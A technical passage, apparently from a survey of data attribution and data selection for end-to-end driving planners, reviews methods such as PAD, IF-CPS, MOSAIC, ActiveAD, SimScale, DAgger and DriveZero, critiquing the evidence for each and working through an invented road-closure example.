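Xu and colleagues scored the same 208,413 clips separately for three planners, DiffusionDrive, LTF and MeanFuser. The rank correlations between the three sets of scores were only 0.026 to 0.107. They also took the top-scoring quarter of clips for each planner and, for each pair of planners, divided the number of clips in both quarters by the number in either. This gave 0.146 to 0.155, barely above the 1/7 (0.143) expected for two quarters chosen at random.

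They conclude that a clip has no value independent of the policy that learns from it. This is plausible because one planner may already handle what another still has to learn. But noise in the estimates could also make the planners' values disagree. Each planner's values come from one trained checkpoint, and for DiffusionDrive and MeanFuser, each clip's gradient comes from a single random draw of the noise used in training. If only a tenth of the variation in each set of values were repeatable, two planners whose true values agreed perfectly would show a correlation of 0.1.

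The missing control is to retrain DiffusionDrive with another seed and score the pool again. A high correlation between the two sets of values would support the conclusion, while a low one would suggest that much of the disagreement is noise. It would also be useful to train LTF on the clips chosen for DiffusionDrive. If LTF improved as much as it does with its own selection, the choice of planner would matter less than the correlations suggest. Until someone runs these tests, an engineer who changes the planner should score the clips again rather than reuse the old list.

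### IF-CPS and simulated control tasks

PAD's scores take no account of how an early error affects the rest of a drive. IF-CPS, which Li and colleagues published in March 2026, tries to include this for controllers that learn from demonstrations. It combines three scores. The first uses the smoothed measure of safety violations as its target. The other two add up a demonstration's influence on the controller's error at each time step, $I_t$, with different weights:

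$$I_{\text{trajectory}}=\sum_t\gamma^t I_t,\qquad I_{\text{propagated}}=\sum_t\gamma^t\,\lVert\Phi(t,0)\rVert\,I_t$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, early steps count more than late ones. $\lVert\Phi(t,0)\rVert$ is the largest factor by which a small initial disturbance can grow by step $t$. Computing it requires a model of how the system responds to control. Engineers have good models of a car's steering and brakes, but not of how other drivers will react.

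Li and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, flying a quadrotor in a figure of eight, heating a building and running a chemical reactor. For each task, they trained a small network on 100 demonstrations, after making 5–20% of them faulty. They used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well the scores separated faulty demonstrations from good ones. The table shows the results when 10% of the demonstrations were faulty, averaged over three seeds.

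| Task | Standard influence function | IF-CPS |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Pendulum | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Lander | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Quadrotor | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Building heating | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Chemical reactor | 0.33 | 0.73 |

Li and colleagues report that IF-CPS beat the standard method in 18 of the 24 combinations of task and fault rate, tied in two and lost in four. The averages in their table give 20 wins, three ties and one loss. IF-CPS usually did better by either count, but the standard method was a weak baseline, scoring below 0.5 in 11 combinations. The paper leaves comparisons with TRAK and other methods to future work.

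The quadrotor results show that three seeds are too few for firm conclusions. With 20% faulty demonstrations, IF-CPS averaged 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what two perfect scores and one zero would give. A zero means that every faulty demonstration ranked below every good one, so an engineer who relied on that ranking would have removed only good data. Yet the separate count of detected faults for the quadrotor is a perfect 20 out of 20.

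Finding planted faults also differs from explaining a behaviour. The clips of drivers steering through gaps show good driving, but they can still cause the policy to steer into the fence. Li and colleagues did retrain some controllers after removing the highest-scoring 30% of demonstrations, and the cart-pole and quadrotor controllers recovered close to expert behaviour. But the plotted examples compare them with controllers trained on the faulty data, not with controllers retrained after a random removal.

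### What an attribution report should contain

A report on the blocked-road test should include enough detail for a colleague to repeat it and see which results would have counted against the claim. The entries below are invented, and each average is taken over six training runs with a standard deviation of 1.2 metres.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and scenes | Metres of planned path beyond the fence, on 40 simulated closures that played no part in the scoring |
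| Unchanged data | 7.0 m on average; all six policies fail |
| Prediction, written before retraining | Removing 400 named gap clips shortens the path by 6 m |
| Named clips removed | 2.5 m |
| Random 400 removed | 6.8 m |
| Nearest 400 removed | 5.9 m |
| Effect compared with random removal | −4.3 m, 95% interval −5.8 to −2.8 |
| Joint removal with the late-braking clips | 2.6 m, no sign of an interaction |
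| Catastrophic regressions on 5,000 ordinary scenes | 34, against 31 between two runs on unchanged data |
| Neighbouring situations | The car wrongly stops at 12% of half-closed streets, up from 3% |
| Scope | One planner; score the clips again if it changes |

The results in this example support the attribution claim. Removing the clips has a smaller effect than predicted, but the effect is far larger than that of removing random clips and clearly larger than that of removing the nearest neighbours. Deleting the clips would still be a poor repair, because the car now stops at four times as many half-closed streets.

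## Choosing which recorded driving to add or remove

Deleting the clips of drivers steering through gaps would remove examples that the policy needs on half-closed streets. The engineer may do better to keep those clips and find more recordings of drivers at closed streets, give the existing recordings of closed streets more weight, or correct their labels. These repairs need no new driving, but they can't teach the policy a response that no recorded driver showed.

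### Finding more clips of the failure class

Retrieval makes sense when the training set contains only a few relevant clips and the company's archive is much larger. A vision-language model converts images and text into comparable vectors, and the engineer ranks the archive by similarity to a phrase such as "fence across the whole road" or to example images.

Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAD*, built a test of such searches from 423,798 images in 11 driving datasets. Annotators checked every image for 90 rare classes, at more than a minute per image, which comes to over 7,000 hours of work. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images. One of the test's measures is R-Precision:

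$$RP_c=\frac{r_c(K_c)}{K_c}$$

Here $K_c$ is the number of images that contain class $c$, and $r_c(K_c)$ is how many of them appear in the first $K_c$ results. If an archive has ten images of closed streets and four are among the first ten results, the R-Precision is 0.4. Text queries worked better than example images, and fine-tuning on the dataset's labels helped considerably, but Embacher and colleagues still call the results unsatisfactory.

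An engineer can compensate for a low R-Precision by looking through the first thousand results. A search that finds only large, nearby fences in daylight is a bigger problem, because the retrained policy may still fail at night. Varied searches like Meteor's reduce this risk. As with any similarity search, the engineer also has to check what the driver did in each clip.

Recordings also contain driving by other people. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak, 2025) turns the tracked paths of nearby vehicles into extra demonstrations. The method picks vehicle $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{h_i/\tau}$, where $h_i$ is its total change of heading in radians. With $\tau=0.5$, a car that turns around at a fence is about 500 times as likely to be picked as one that drives straight on. A car that stops and waits gets no preference, although it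 would be just as useful here.

With 1,000 training scenarios, this raised the planner PLUTO's driving score from 58.6 to 60.3 at $\tau=0.5$, but lowered it to 57.2 at $\tau=0.1$. PLUTO takes object positions as input, which can be recomputed from another car's viewpoint, whereas a camera policy would need images from that viewpoint.

### Giving rare clips more weight

If the right clips are already in the training set but too few to matter, the engineer can raise their weights $w_i$ in the loss:

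$$L_w(\theta)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If ten clips in a million show closed streets, giving each of them a weight of 1,000 raises their share of the total weight from 0.001% to about 1%. But they still show only ten streets, and the network can lower its loss by memorising the shopfront beside each fence. Training also becomes noisier, as the effective sample size, usually computed as $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, falls from a million to about 93,000. If the error on the ten clips drops to almost zero while the error on closures in other streets stays the same, the policy has probably memorised the clips.

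Rebalancing does the same for whole groups. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *ActiveAD*, give group $x$, with $n_x$ recordings, the share

$$P_x=\frac{n_x^{\gamma}}{\sum_z n_z^{\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma=1$ the groups keep their natural proportions, and with $\gamma=0$ they get equal shares. Lu and colleagues used the formula to pick 70 of nuScenes' 700 training scenes, grouping them by weather and light and then by manoeuvre. Lowering $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.5 raised the number of rainy night scenes from two to six. The average planning error fell from 0.90 to 0.83 metres and the collision rate from 0.46% to 0.43%. For ten closures among a million clips, $\gamma=0.5$ would give the closures a share of about 0.3%, so each would be repeated about 300 times as often as an ordinary clip.

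Giving more weight to clips of closed streets can also make the policy overcautious elsewhere, because slowing down near every barrier is an easy way to reduce the error on those clips. The engineer can counter this by raising the weight of clips from half-closed streets where the driver carried on. It is safer to increase the weights in steps, retraining after each one, and to stop when errors on half-closed streets start to rise.

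### Correcting and deleting demonstrations

Correction suits clips with good driving but a misleading label. In Waymo's dataset, for example, a clip of a driver turning right at a street closed by a fence would have the route command "right". The engineer could change it to "straight", which is what a navigation system unaware of the closure would give. The command would then no longer predict the turn, so the policy would be more likely to learn to respond to the fence. The engineer has to watch each clip first, because if the driver turned for some other reason, the new label would teach the policy to ignore its route.

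Automatic labels need particular care on unusual streets. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) derived driving commands from maps. The few discrepancies they found often came from unusual or complex road layouts.

Deleting clips is appropriate when they show driving that the policy should never copy, such as a driver squeezing past a closure along the pavement. Automatically deleting clips with unusually high loss is risky, because a policy that drives into fences has a high loss on exactly the clips that show drivers stopping. When good clips cause harm because there are too many of them, as with the gap clips, lowering their weight is safer than deleting them all.

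### What more data buys on average

A company could also skip the choosing and record more of everything. To measure what this achieves, Naumann and colleagues, working at NVIDIA, trained a camera-based policy on datasets ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours. They measured how far the end of each planned path lay from the recorded position three seconds ahead. The curve that best fitted the overall error was

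$$y=\epsilon_\infty+\beta x^{c}$$

where $x$ is the number of hours and $y$ is the error relative to its highest value. The exponent, $c=-0.396$, means that doubling the data removes about 24% of the error above the floor. The floor, $\epsilon_\infty=0.543$, is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. With $\beta=1.358$, the curve gives an error of 0.581 at 8,192 hours, so no amount of further data would lower it by more than about 6.6%.

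Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours of driving data, a 3% improvement 29,000 and a 5% improvement 273,000. Even these figures may be too low. A curve fitted to the results up to 2,048 hours predicted that the policy would need 4,793 hours to reach a given error, but it needed 8,192. The amount of data needed also depends on the network, as a policy with a larger image network needed only about 3,000 hours to match what the smaller one achieved with 8,192.

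Lane keeping made up 91.8% of the data, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%. The fitted curves imply that between the smallest and largest datasets, the error fell by about 42% for lane keeping, 41% for turns and 30% for lane changes. A less common skill can therefore improve as much as the average or less. With the largest dataset, the error for turns was still 1.73 metres, twice that for lane keeping. Lane changes are 3,000 times as common as the invented rate for closed streets, so these curves provide little evidence about the long tail.

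*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of Waymo's driving to study models that forecast the paths of several road users from object tracks and maps. The loss again followed a power law plus a constant, this time as a function of training computation. With ten times the computation, the best results came from a model about four times as large, trained on nearly three times as many examples. The exponents differed between cars, pedestrians and cyclists, but the paper does not break the results down by traffic situation.

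Baniodeh and colleagues also turned their models into driving policies, which failed less often in simulation as computation increased. But NVIDIA's policy stopped improving in closed loop after 256 hours of driving data, when it drove about a kilometre between departures from the road. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed the link between open-loop and closed-loop gains because they compared different designs. That doesn't explain NVIDIA's plateau, because the design stayed the same. However, NVIDIA's policy had to work with simulated camera images, and its test covered only two motorway scenarios with little traffic.

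### Targeted clips against sheer volume

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, compared the two strategies on up to four million clips from the carmaker Li Auto. The policy's open-loop error was proportional to $x^{-0.188}$, where $x$ is the amount of training data, so four times as much data lowers the error by about 23%. They then kept the total at two million clips and increased the number of clips from two rare types of situation that the policy handled badly.

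| Type of situation | Clips of this type | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change on a subsidiary road | 4,972 → 7,218 → 21,836 | 0.788 → 0.711 → 0.529 |
| Joining a main road from a subsidiary road | 643 → 1,485 → 2,569 | 0.786 → 0.653 → 0.593 |

In the second row, about 1,900 extra clips lowered the error by about 25%. According to the general curve, an average situation would need about seven million extra clips of all types for the same gain. This is good evidence for targeting, but it is open-loop, and the table omits the other 21 types, so we don't know whether they got worse.

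The same study also provides one of the best arguments for recording indiscriminately. Zheng and colleagues left two types of situation out of training: steering around an obstacle at motorway speed and waiting to turn. With 50,000 clips of other situations, the policy did badly on both. With two million, it did almost as well on them as on similar types it had trained on, and its error on the motorway obstacles was lower than on some of those types. It had apparently combined what it learned from driving fast and from avoiding obstacles at low speed. A policy might likewise learn to stop at a fence from barriers it drove past and red lights it stopped at, although results on the blocked roads in Fail2Drive show that this can't be taken for granted.

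Broad recording also covers failures that nobody has thought of yet, which a search would miss. Imitation needs no hand-drawn labels, so the extra hours can take fairly little work to use. The recordings also capture how other road users drive. Baniodeh and colleagues estimate that ten miles of such observation are worth two to three miles of demonstration, although all their observations came from Waymo's own cars. The researchers still curated Waymo's dataset, removing duplicates and filtering for interesting and varied driving, including road closures.

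### MOSAIC

*Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a three-step method that uses scaling curves to decide which clips to add.

1. Divide the available clips into clusters, by city or by the content of written descriptions. Within each cluster, rank the clips by the current policy's EPDMS on them. The paper's description of the method puts high scores first, but its test of ranking without clusters takes the lowest scores first, which makes more sense for finding weaknesses.
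2. For each cluster, continue training the policy briefly with two different numbers of added clips, and fit a curve to the gains in EPDMS.
3. Add one clip at a time, always from the cluster with the largest expected gain from its next clip.

The curve for cluster $i$ is

$$\Delta U_i(n)=a_i\big(1-e^{-n/\tau_i}\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of added clips, $a_i$ is the largest gain the cluster can give, and $\tau_i$ sets how slowly that gain levels off. Two pilot runs are just enough to determine two parameters, so they leave no data to test the shape of the curve.

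Dimlioglu and colleagues tested MOSAIC on the planner Hydra-MDP with two pools of ten-second clips. OpenScene supplied 31,539 clips of general driving, and Navtrain supplied 4,141 that its makers had filtered for difficulty. They compared MOSAIC with random selection and three other methods. Uncertainty selection picks clips where the planner's scores are spread most evenly over its candidate paths, Coreset picks the clip least like those already chosen, and Chameleon sets each cluster's share from the planner's internal features.

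| Method | EPDMS with 4,000 OpenScene clips added | EPDMS with 1,600 Navtrain clips added |
|---|---|---|
| No added clips | 72.0 | 84.0 |
| Uncertainty | 73.5 | 87.8 |
| Random | 80.4 | 88.6 |
| Chameleon | 82.9 | 89.5 |
| Coreset | 83.6 | 89.3 |
| MOSAIC | 84.3 | 90.2 |

MOSAIC matched the random selections in the table with 82% fewer clips on OpenScene and 63% fewer on Navtrain. With clusters based on descriptions, 2,400 Navtrain clips were enough to match training on all 4,141, which is 42% fewer. At the largest budget on OpenScene, counting the pilot runs, MOSAIC needed 57% less computation than random selection but only 16% less than Coreset.

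MOSAIC assumes that gains from different clusters add up. With 800 Navtrain clips, the summed curves predicted a score of 90.6, but the actual score was 89.1. The total score can also hide a trade-off between sub-scores. With 400 Navtrain clips, MOSAIC's selection raised the collision sub-score from 95.3 to 97.8 but lowered progress from 88.1 to 87.6. Random selection raised progress to 88.8.

MOSAIC wouldn't repair the fence failure unless the evaluation included closed streets, because clips of closures would otherwise show no gain. An engineer could add separate measures for closed and half-closed streets.

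### An example with two competing measures

Suppose cluster A contains drivers stopping at closed streets, and cluster B contains drivers passing half-closed ones. One measure is the percentage of closed streets where the car stops, the other the percentage of half-closed streets where it drives on. The invented pilot runs give these effects in percentage points:

| Cluster | Effect on stopping at closures | Effect on driving on at half-closures |
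|---|---|---|
| A | $+40(1-e^{-n/100})$ | $-10(1-e^{-n/100})$ |
| B | $-4(1-e^{-n/50})$ | $+16(1-e^{-n/50})$ |

If the score is the average of the two measures, A's curve is $15(1-e^{-n/100})$ and B's is $6(1-e^{-n/50})$. The first clip from A adds 0.149 points and the first from B adds 0.119, so the method starts with A. After 23 clips, A's next clip would add slightly less than B's first, so the method begins to choose clips from both. With a budget of 200 clips, it ends with 141 from A and 59 from B.

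| Clips from A and B | Closures | Half-closures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 0 | +34.6 | −8.6 | +13.0 |
| 141 and 59 | +27.5 | +3.5 | +15.5 |
| 100 and 100 | +21.8 | +7.5 | +14.7 |
| 0 and 200 | −3.9 | +15.7 | +5.9 |

Choosing only closure clips gives the largest gain at closures but makes the car stop where it should drive on. The best mixture improves both measures. A single curve per cluster works here only because both effects level off at the same rate. If the extra caution built up more slowly than the gain at closures, the average of the two measures would rise and then fall, a shape MOSAIC's curve can't fit. Fitting each measure separately would reveal the problem.

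### Rarity, difficulty, uncertainty and planning error

When the archive is too large to watch, the engineer needs a score that picks out useful clips. Rarity alone is a poor score, because a clip of someone pushing a shopping trolley along the pavement is rare in driving data, but the policy may learn nothing from it. In their survey of end-to-end training, Xu and colleagues therefore propose scoring each scene by a weighted sum of its physical risk, the model's uncertainty about it and its distance from the existing training data.

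Selecting driving data by the planner's uncertainty did worse than random selection in every MOSAIC comparison. A planner can be unsure because several paths are equally good, as in an empty car park, and it can be certain even when its chosen path goes through a fence. Selecting by difficulty has worked better. According to Sonmez and colleagues, Bronstein and colleagues trained a planner on the 10% of a dataset that a separate network rated hardest, and it performed as well as one trained on all the data, with fewer collisions.

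Planning error, the distance between the planned and recorded paths, is the most direct measure of difficulty for a policy and needs no labels. Lu and colleagues combined it with two other signals in ActiveAD, which chooses the scenes that are worth labelling by hand. It starts with a varied 10% of nuScenes and trains the planner VAD-Tiny on it. It then scores the remaining scenes, adds the top 10% of the dataset and retrains, and repeats this once. The score is

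$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{error}}+\mathcal L_{\text{near}}+\mathcal L_{\text{others}}$$

The second term is high when the planned path comes close to the predicted path of another road user, and the third is high when the paths of nearby road users are hard to predict. All three terms are scaled between 0 and 1.

| Training data | Average path error (m) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 0.70 | 0.25 |
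| Random 30% | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 30%, by planning error | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 30%, by planning error and near-collisions | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| 30%, by all three signals | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Selecting scenes by planning error alone matched the full dataset on path error but barely reduced collisions compared with random selection. Small differences in this table may be noise, since this method's path error was 0.68 metres with 20% of the data and 0.70 with 30%. Coreset, the strongest rival on OpenScene, had a collision rate of 0.54% here, worse than random, so a method's success on one dataset is weak evidence that it will work on another. Lu and colleagues also found that training on 30% of the scenes left the planner far worse at perception and at predicting other road users, which is another reason to keep broad data.

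The two extra signals would help little with the fence, because they depend on other road users. Planning error would work well if the archive contains drivers who stopped, since the policy's path through the fence would differ greatly from theirs. But it would also pick out clips where the policy planned a different but equally safe path, so someone still has to watch the top results.

The ranking goes out of date when the policy changes. Once the policy stops reliably at fences, more clips of fences add little, and clips of streets closed by parked lorries may matter more. Xu and colleagues recommend rescoring the data as the model learns and recording which version of the dataset produced each checkpoint. If a later policy starts stopping at half-closed streets, the engineer can then compare its dataset with the earlier one and see which clips differ.

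## Producing the missing situations: simulation, corrective demonstrations and reinforcement learning

Selecting clips only helps if enough of the right ones were recorded. If a company's archive contains only three examples of drivers stopping at closed streets, the engineer has to produce more. The table lists the main ways to do this.

| Route | Input | Steps | Output | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
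| Synthetic clips | Recorded or generated scenes, and an expert that supplies paths | Change the scene or the car's position, render images, attach the expert's path | New clips for imitation | The expert drives badly, or the images contain a telltale flaw |
| Corrective demonstrations | The current policy and an expert | Let the policy drive, label the right action wherever it ends up, retrain | Clips of the policy's own mistakes, with corrections | Labels come too late or depend on information the policy lacks |
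| Reinforcement learning | Starting scenes, a simulator and a reward | Let the policy try actions and reinforce those that earn more | A changed policy and a record of simulated drives | The policy exploits a gap in the reward or the simulator |

### Moving the car in a recorded street

Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SimScale*, created the kind of synthetic clips from which PAD later made its selections. They started with about 100,000 recorded scenes and used the following steps:

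1. Reconstruct the street with 3D Gaussian splatting, which turns recorded images into a cloud of soft coloured blobs that a computer can render from new viewpoints.
2. Move the car along a different path for four seconds, so that it ends up to 20 metres ahead of or behind its recorded position and up to two metres to the side. Other vehicles react to it.
3. Ask an expert for a path for the next four seconds.
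4. Discard the path if it breaks a rule or makes too little progress. Otherwise, render the camera images and save the clip.

They compared two experts. The first searches a library of human paths for one that leads back to where the recorded driver ended up, and it yielded 147,000 clips. The second, PDM-Closed, is a rule-based planner that receives the true position of every object, and it yielded 237,000. The table shows the best result for each policy.

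| Policy | navhard, real clips only | navhard, with synthetic clips | NavTest, real clips only | NavTest, with synthetic clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 | 30.2 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 | 32.6 | 84.2 | 85.9 |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller image network | 38.3 | 46.9 | 82.3 | 84.6 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger image network | 41.9 | 48.0 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

The gains on navhard are several times the usual variation between training runs. But the second stage of navhard also uses Gaussian splatting to show places near a recorded path, so it closely resembles the synthetic clips, and some of the gain could come from the policy adapting to rendered images. On NavTest, which contains only real images, the gains were 0.8 to 2.9 points.

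These clips would do little to help the car at the fence, because the method moves the car without adding anything to the street. An engineer would have to insert a fence after the first step. The filter would probably have to change too, because Tian and colleagues discard expert paths with a progress score below 0.5, and a correct stop at a fence could score lower.

Mobileye uses its tool Genario to generate missing content of this kind, although the company's account doesn't show that this repairs failures.

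World models, networks that generate video of what happens next, can also produce new scenes. OpenDriveLab's *Autonomous Driving* lists one, ReSim, that covers dangerous actions as well as good driving. A world model trained only on good driving was given no examples of a car hitting a fence, so it might show the car passing through unharmed.

### How a synthetic clip can teach a new fault

A policy that imitates an expert also learns the expert's faults. PDM-Closed, a rule-based expert, drives jerkily, with a smoothness score (EC) of 25.4 in the second stage of navhard. DiffusionDrive's score fell from 72.8 to 31.9 after it was trained on PDM-Closed's paths. The expert's jerky driving can't fully explain this drop, though Tian and colleagues attribute it to the rule-based expert. The score also fell, to 46.8, when DiffusionDrive was trained on the human paths.

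An expert could make the policy worse at handling the fence. Suppose the engineer inserts the fence into the images but forgets to add it to the simulator's list of obstacles. The rule-based planner drives straight through, the path passes every check, and a clip showing a path through the fence is added to the training set. An expert that brakes before the fence is visible would instead teach the policy to brake for something else in the image.

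Expert paths for the same scene can also conflict, even when each is good. LTF predicts a single path, and its score began to fall once synthetic clips outnumbered real ones. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the growing variety of expert paths for the same original scene, because a single-path policy tends to average them. DiffusionDrive, which can represent several paths, kept improving.

A flaw in synthetic images is most dangerous when it predicts an action. If every synthetic clip shows a closed street and the renderer leaves a faint blur around objects, the policy can learn to stop for the blur and still drive into real fences. Rendering open and half-closed streets with the same tool weakens the correlation between the blur and stopping.

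Tian and colleagues tested how image quality affects training by using equal numbers of clips from good and poor reconstructions. Clips from good reconstructions gave higher scores in all eight comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.6 points. Clips from poor ones still gave scores roughly two to three points higher than real data alone, which suggests that moderate flaws do limited harm when they appear in all kinds of clips.

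Another way to avoid rendering flaws is to keep the real images and give each one several paths. Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CLOVER*, generate candidates with different speeds, sideways shifts and stopping points, score them with a rule-based evaluator, and keep a varied set $\mathcal E$ of good ones. The policy proposes 64 paths $\tau_i$, and part of its loss is

$$L_{\text{cover}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal E}\min_i\lVert\tau_i-e\rVert_1$$

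This is low only if every path in $\mathcal E$ has a proposal close to it. The recorded path remains a separate target. In a second stage, a scoring network learns to predict the evaluator's scores, and the policy moves its proposals towards those the network ranks highest. The policy could learn to exploit errors in the predicted scores, so Ang and colleagues penalise large departures from its earlier proposals.

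The "closed loop" in CLOVER's full title refers to the loop between the proposals and the scores, and the car never drives during training. CLOVER scored 48.3 on navhard, about the same as the best single policy in *SimScale*. In the fence case, CLOVER could add a stopping path to a clip in which the driver turned around, but it couldn't turn a recording of an open street into a recording of a closed street.

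### Real and simulated roadworks

*WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated training data for motorway roadworks. The real data covers 32 km of driving through one site in Germany. The simulated data covers six road layouts, built in CARLA with the signs and markings of six countries or regions. A rule-based agent supplies the paths. The researchers trained two planners and tested them open-loop on real recordings. For the combined training set, they used one-eighth of the frames from each simulated scenario. These are the daytime results.

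| Training data | UniAD path error (m) | UniAD collisions (%) | VAD path error (m) | VAD collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.74 | 2.14 | 0.62 | 1.87 |
| Simulated | 7.57 | 6.98 | 8.32 | 6.78 |
| Both | 0.66 | 1.17 | 0.53 | 1.09 |

Training on simulated data alone produced path errors more than ten times as large as training on real data, and over three times as many collisions. Adding simulated data to real data helped both planners, UniAD and VAD, by day and at night. Their night-time collisions fell by 25% and 18% respectively.

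The training and test recordings come from the same stretch of motorway, so the experiment can't show whether simulated data would help at another site. Nearly a third of the simulated training scenarios show ordinary motorway driving, so the improvement may not come only from the roadworks scenarios. The study's object-detection experiment has a better control. Xie and colleagues first added real recordings of general driving, and adding simulated clips to those still improved all three detectors.

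The detector results also show that images account for part of the problem. By day, a lidar-only detector trained only on simulation kept 23% of the score it reached with real training data, while a camera-only detector kept 10%. Planners that don't use images may therefore transfer more easily from simulation to real roads. *Scaling Planning for Automated Driving using Simplistic Synthetic Data* (2023) reports that a planner trained almost entirely in a lightweight simulation drove safely and comfortably on real roads.

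None of the six layouts closes the road completely, so the right response in each is to merge, shift sideways or continue through a narrower space. Adding these clips to improve the policy's handling of roadworks in general could therefore strengthen its tendency to steer past the fence.

### Letting the policy make its own mistakes

Synthetic clips show situations that an engineer thought of, whereas corrective demonstrations start from situations that the policy actually reaches. The standard method is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works as follows:

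1. Train a policy $\pi_1$ on the recorded clips $D$.
2. Let the current policy $\pi_i$ drive and record the situations it reaches. In early rounds, the expert can take control some of the time.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each situation, whatever the policy did there.
4. Add these situations and labels to $D$, and train $\pi_{i+1}$ on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the policy that drives best on held-out scenes.

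Over the rounds, training comes closer to minimising

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim d_\pi}\big[\ell(\pi(x),y^*(x))\big]$$

where $d_\pi$ is the distribution of situations that the policy causes by driving and $y^*(x)$ is the expert's action. The causal question is therefore what a good driver would do in situations that this policy brings about. Ordinary recordings cover only the situations that good drivers bring about.

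The invented brake-light example shows why this helps with wrong cues. In the original 1,000 frames, a policy that brakes only when the dashboard light is on makes four errors. When the policy then drives towards a pedestrian with the light off, it doesn't brake, and the expert labels 100 of these frames "brake". On the combined data, the policy makes 104 errors in 1,100 frames, so its error rate rises from 0.4% to 9.5%. Retraining on this data strongly penalises relying on the light. This doesn't require knowing which clips led the policy to learn the cue, and DAgger doesn't identify them.

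At the fence, the engineer needs many labels from more than 12 metres away, because a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about that distance to stop even under hard braking of 8 m/s². Labels from a shorter distance can teach the policy to reduce the damage, but not to avoid the collision. On a real road, the safety driver takes over before a collision, and the recording may lack labels for the seconds in which the policy should already have slowed down.

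Human experts also find it hard to judge the right steering angle from a video when they can't feel the car respond. A rule-based expert in a simulator is quicker and cheaper, but it may react to things hidden from the policy's cameras.

### Replacing the expert with a reward

DAgger needs an expert that knows the right action in every situation, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a reward that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report published by the carmaker Xiaomi in September, uses reinforcement learning to train a teacher and then trains a camera policy to imitate it.

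The teacher, DriveRL, has 5.7 million parameters. It receives the positions of road users, a map, traffic lights and two goal points, but no camera images, and controls how quickly acceleration and steering change. It starts training from random parameters. Recorded scenes supply 922,703 starting situations, and the simulator runs up to 196,608 of them at once on 96 processors. Each drive lasts up to 110 steps, or 22 seconds. Training took about 21 hours and 2,400 updates. If every update used a full set of drives, training covered 52 billion steps, or 2.9 million hours of simulated driving.

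The reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t=h_t+(1-d_t)\Big(g_t+\frac1H\prod_{k=1}^{6}q_{t,k}\Big)$$

$h_t$ is a penalty for serious safety events, which end the drive, and $d_t$ is 1 when such an event occurs. The policy receives the bonus $g_t$ once, when it reaches the goal. The six scores $q_{t,k}$ lie between 0 and 1 and cover safety, rules and comfort. Because the formula multiplies them, a zero on any one makes the quality reward for that step zero. With $H=110$, a perfect drive receives a total quality reward of 1.

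On nuPlan, a benchmark for planners that are given the true positions of objects, DriveRL scored 95.16 on the standard test set and 89.97 on the hard set, compared with 93.53 and 85.96 for replaying the human driver's recorded path. The margins are much larger when other cars react, but that comparison is less informative because a replayed path can't adapt to them.

The camera policy, DriveZero, never drives in a simulator during training. For each recorded frame, the teacher continues driving for 20 steps, and DriveZero learns to reproduce that path. Xiaomi's researchers tested three sources of paths with a small version of the policy, measuring performance by PDMS on NavTest.

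| Paths to imitate | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Human driver | 93.92 |
| DriveRL | 93.61 |
| DriveRL, with extra destinations | 94.41 |

The teacher's paths were no better than human ones until the researchers also had it drive to destinations that the recorded driver didn't choose. Its advantage over human recordings, only half a point, therefore came from its ability to provide more demonstrations.

The full policy scored 94.8, the same as the human driver, and 95.3 after training on additional scenes from *SimScale*. It scored higher than the human on progress along the route (92.5 against 87.5), but lower on collisions (99.2 against 100) and time margins (97.3 against 100). DriveZero's scoring network learns from the measure that the benchmark uses, which gives DriveZero an advantage over a human who was simply driving.

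On navhard, DriveZero scored 51.5 without the extra scenes and 57.1 with them. GigaPixel, a camera policy that learned from its teacher through DAgger, scored 50.1. The 1.4-point gap between GigaPixel and DriveZero without the extra scenes is too close to the variation between runs to show which teaching method is better.

A reward doesn't automatically fix the fence failure. In training, DriveRL's goals are places the recorded car later reached, so the way to them was open. On the road, the goals come from the planned route, which may continue beyond the fence. The engineer would have to add closed streets with goals beyond the fence to the training data, and make the penalty for hitting the fence larger than the arrival bonus.

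Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *World Engine* that collisions fell by 45.5% in an industrial simulator, which matches the 45% fall in the summary of Geiger's talks. They also report about 200 km of driving on real roads without a disengagement, where a human has to take over. At 95% confidence, that is still compatible with one disengagement every 67 km.

### Concentrating on dangerous moments

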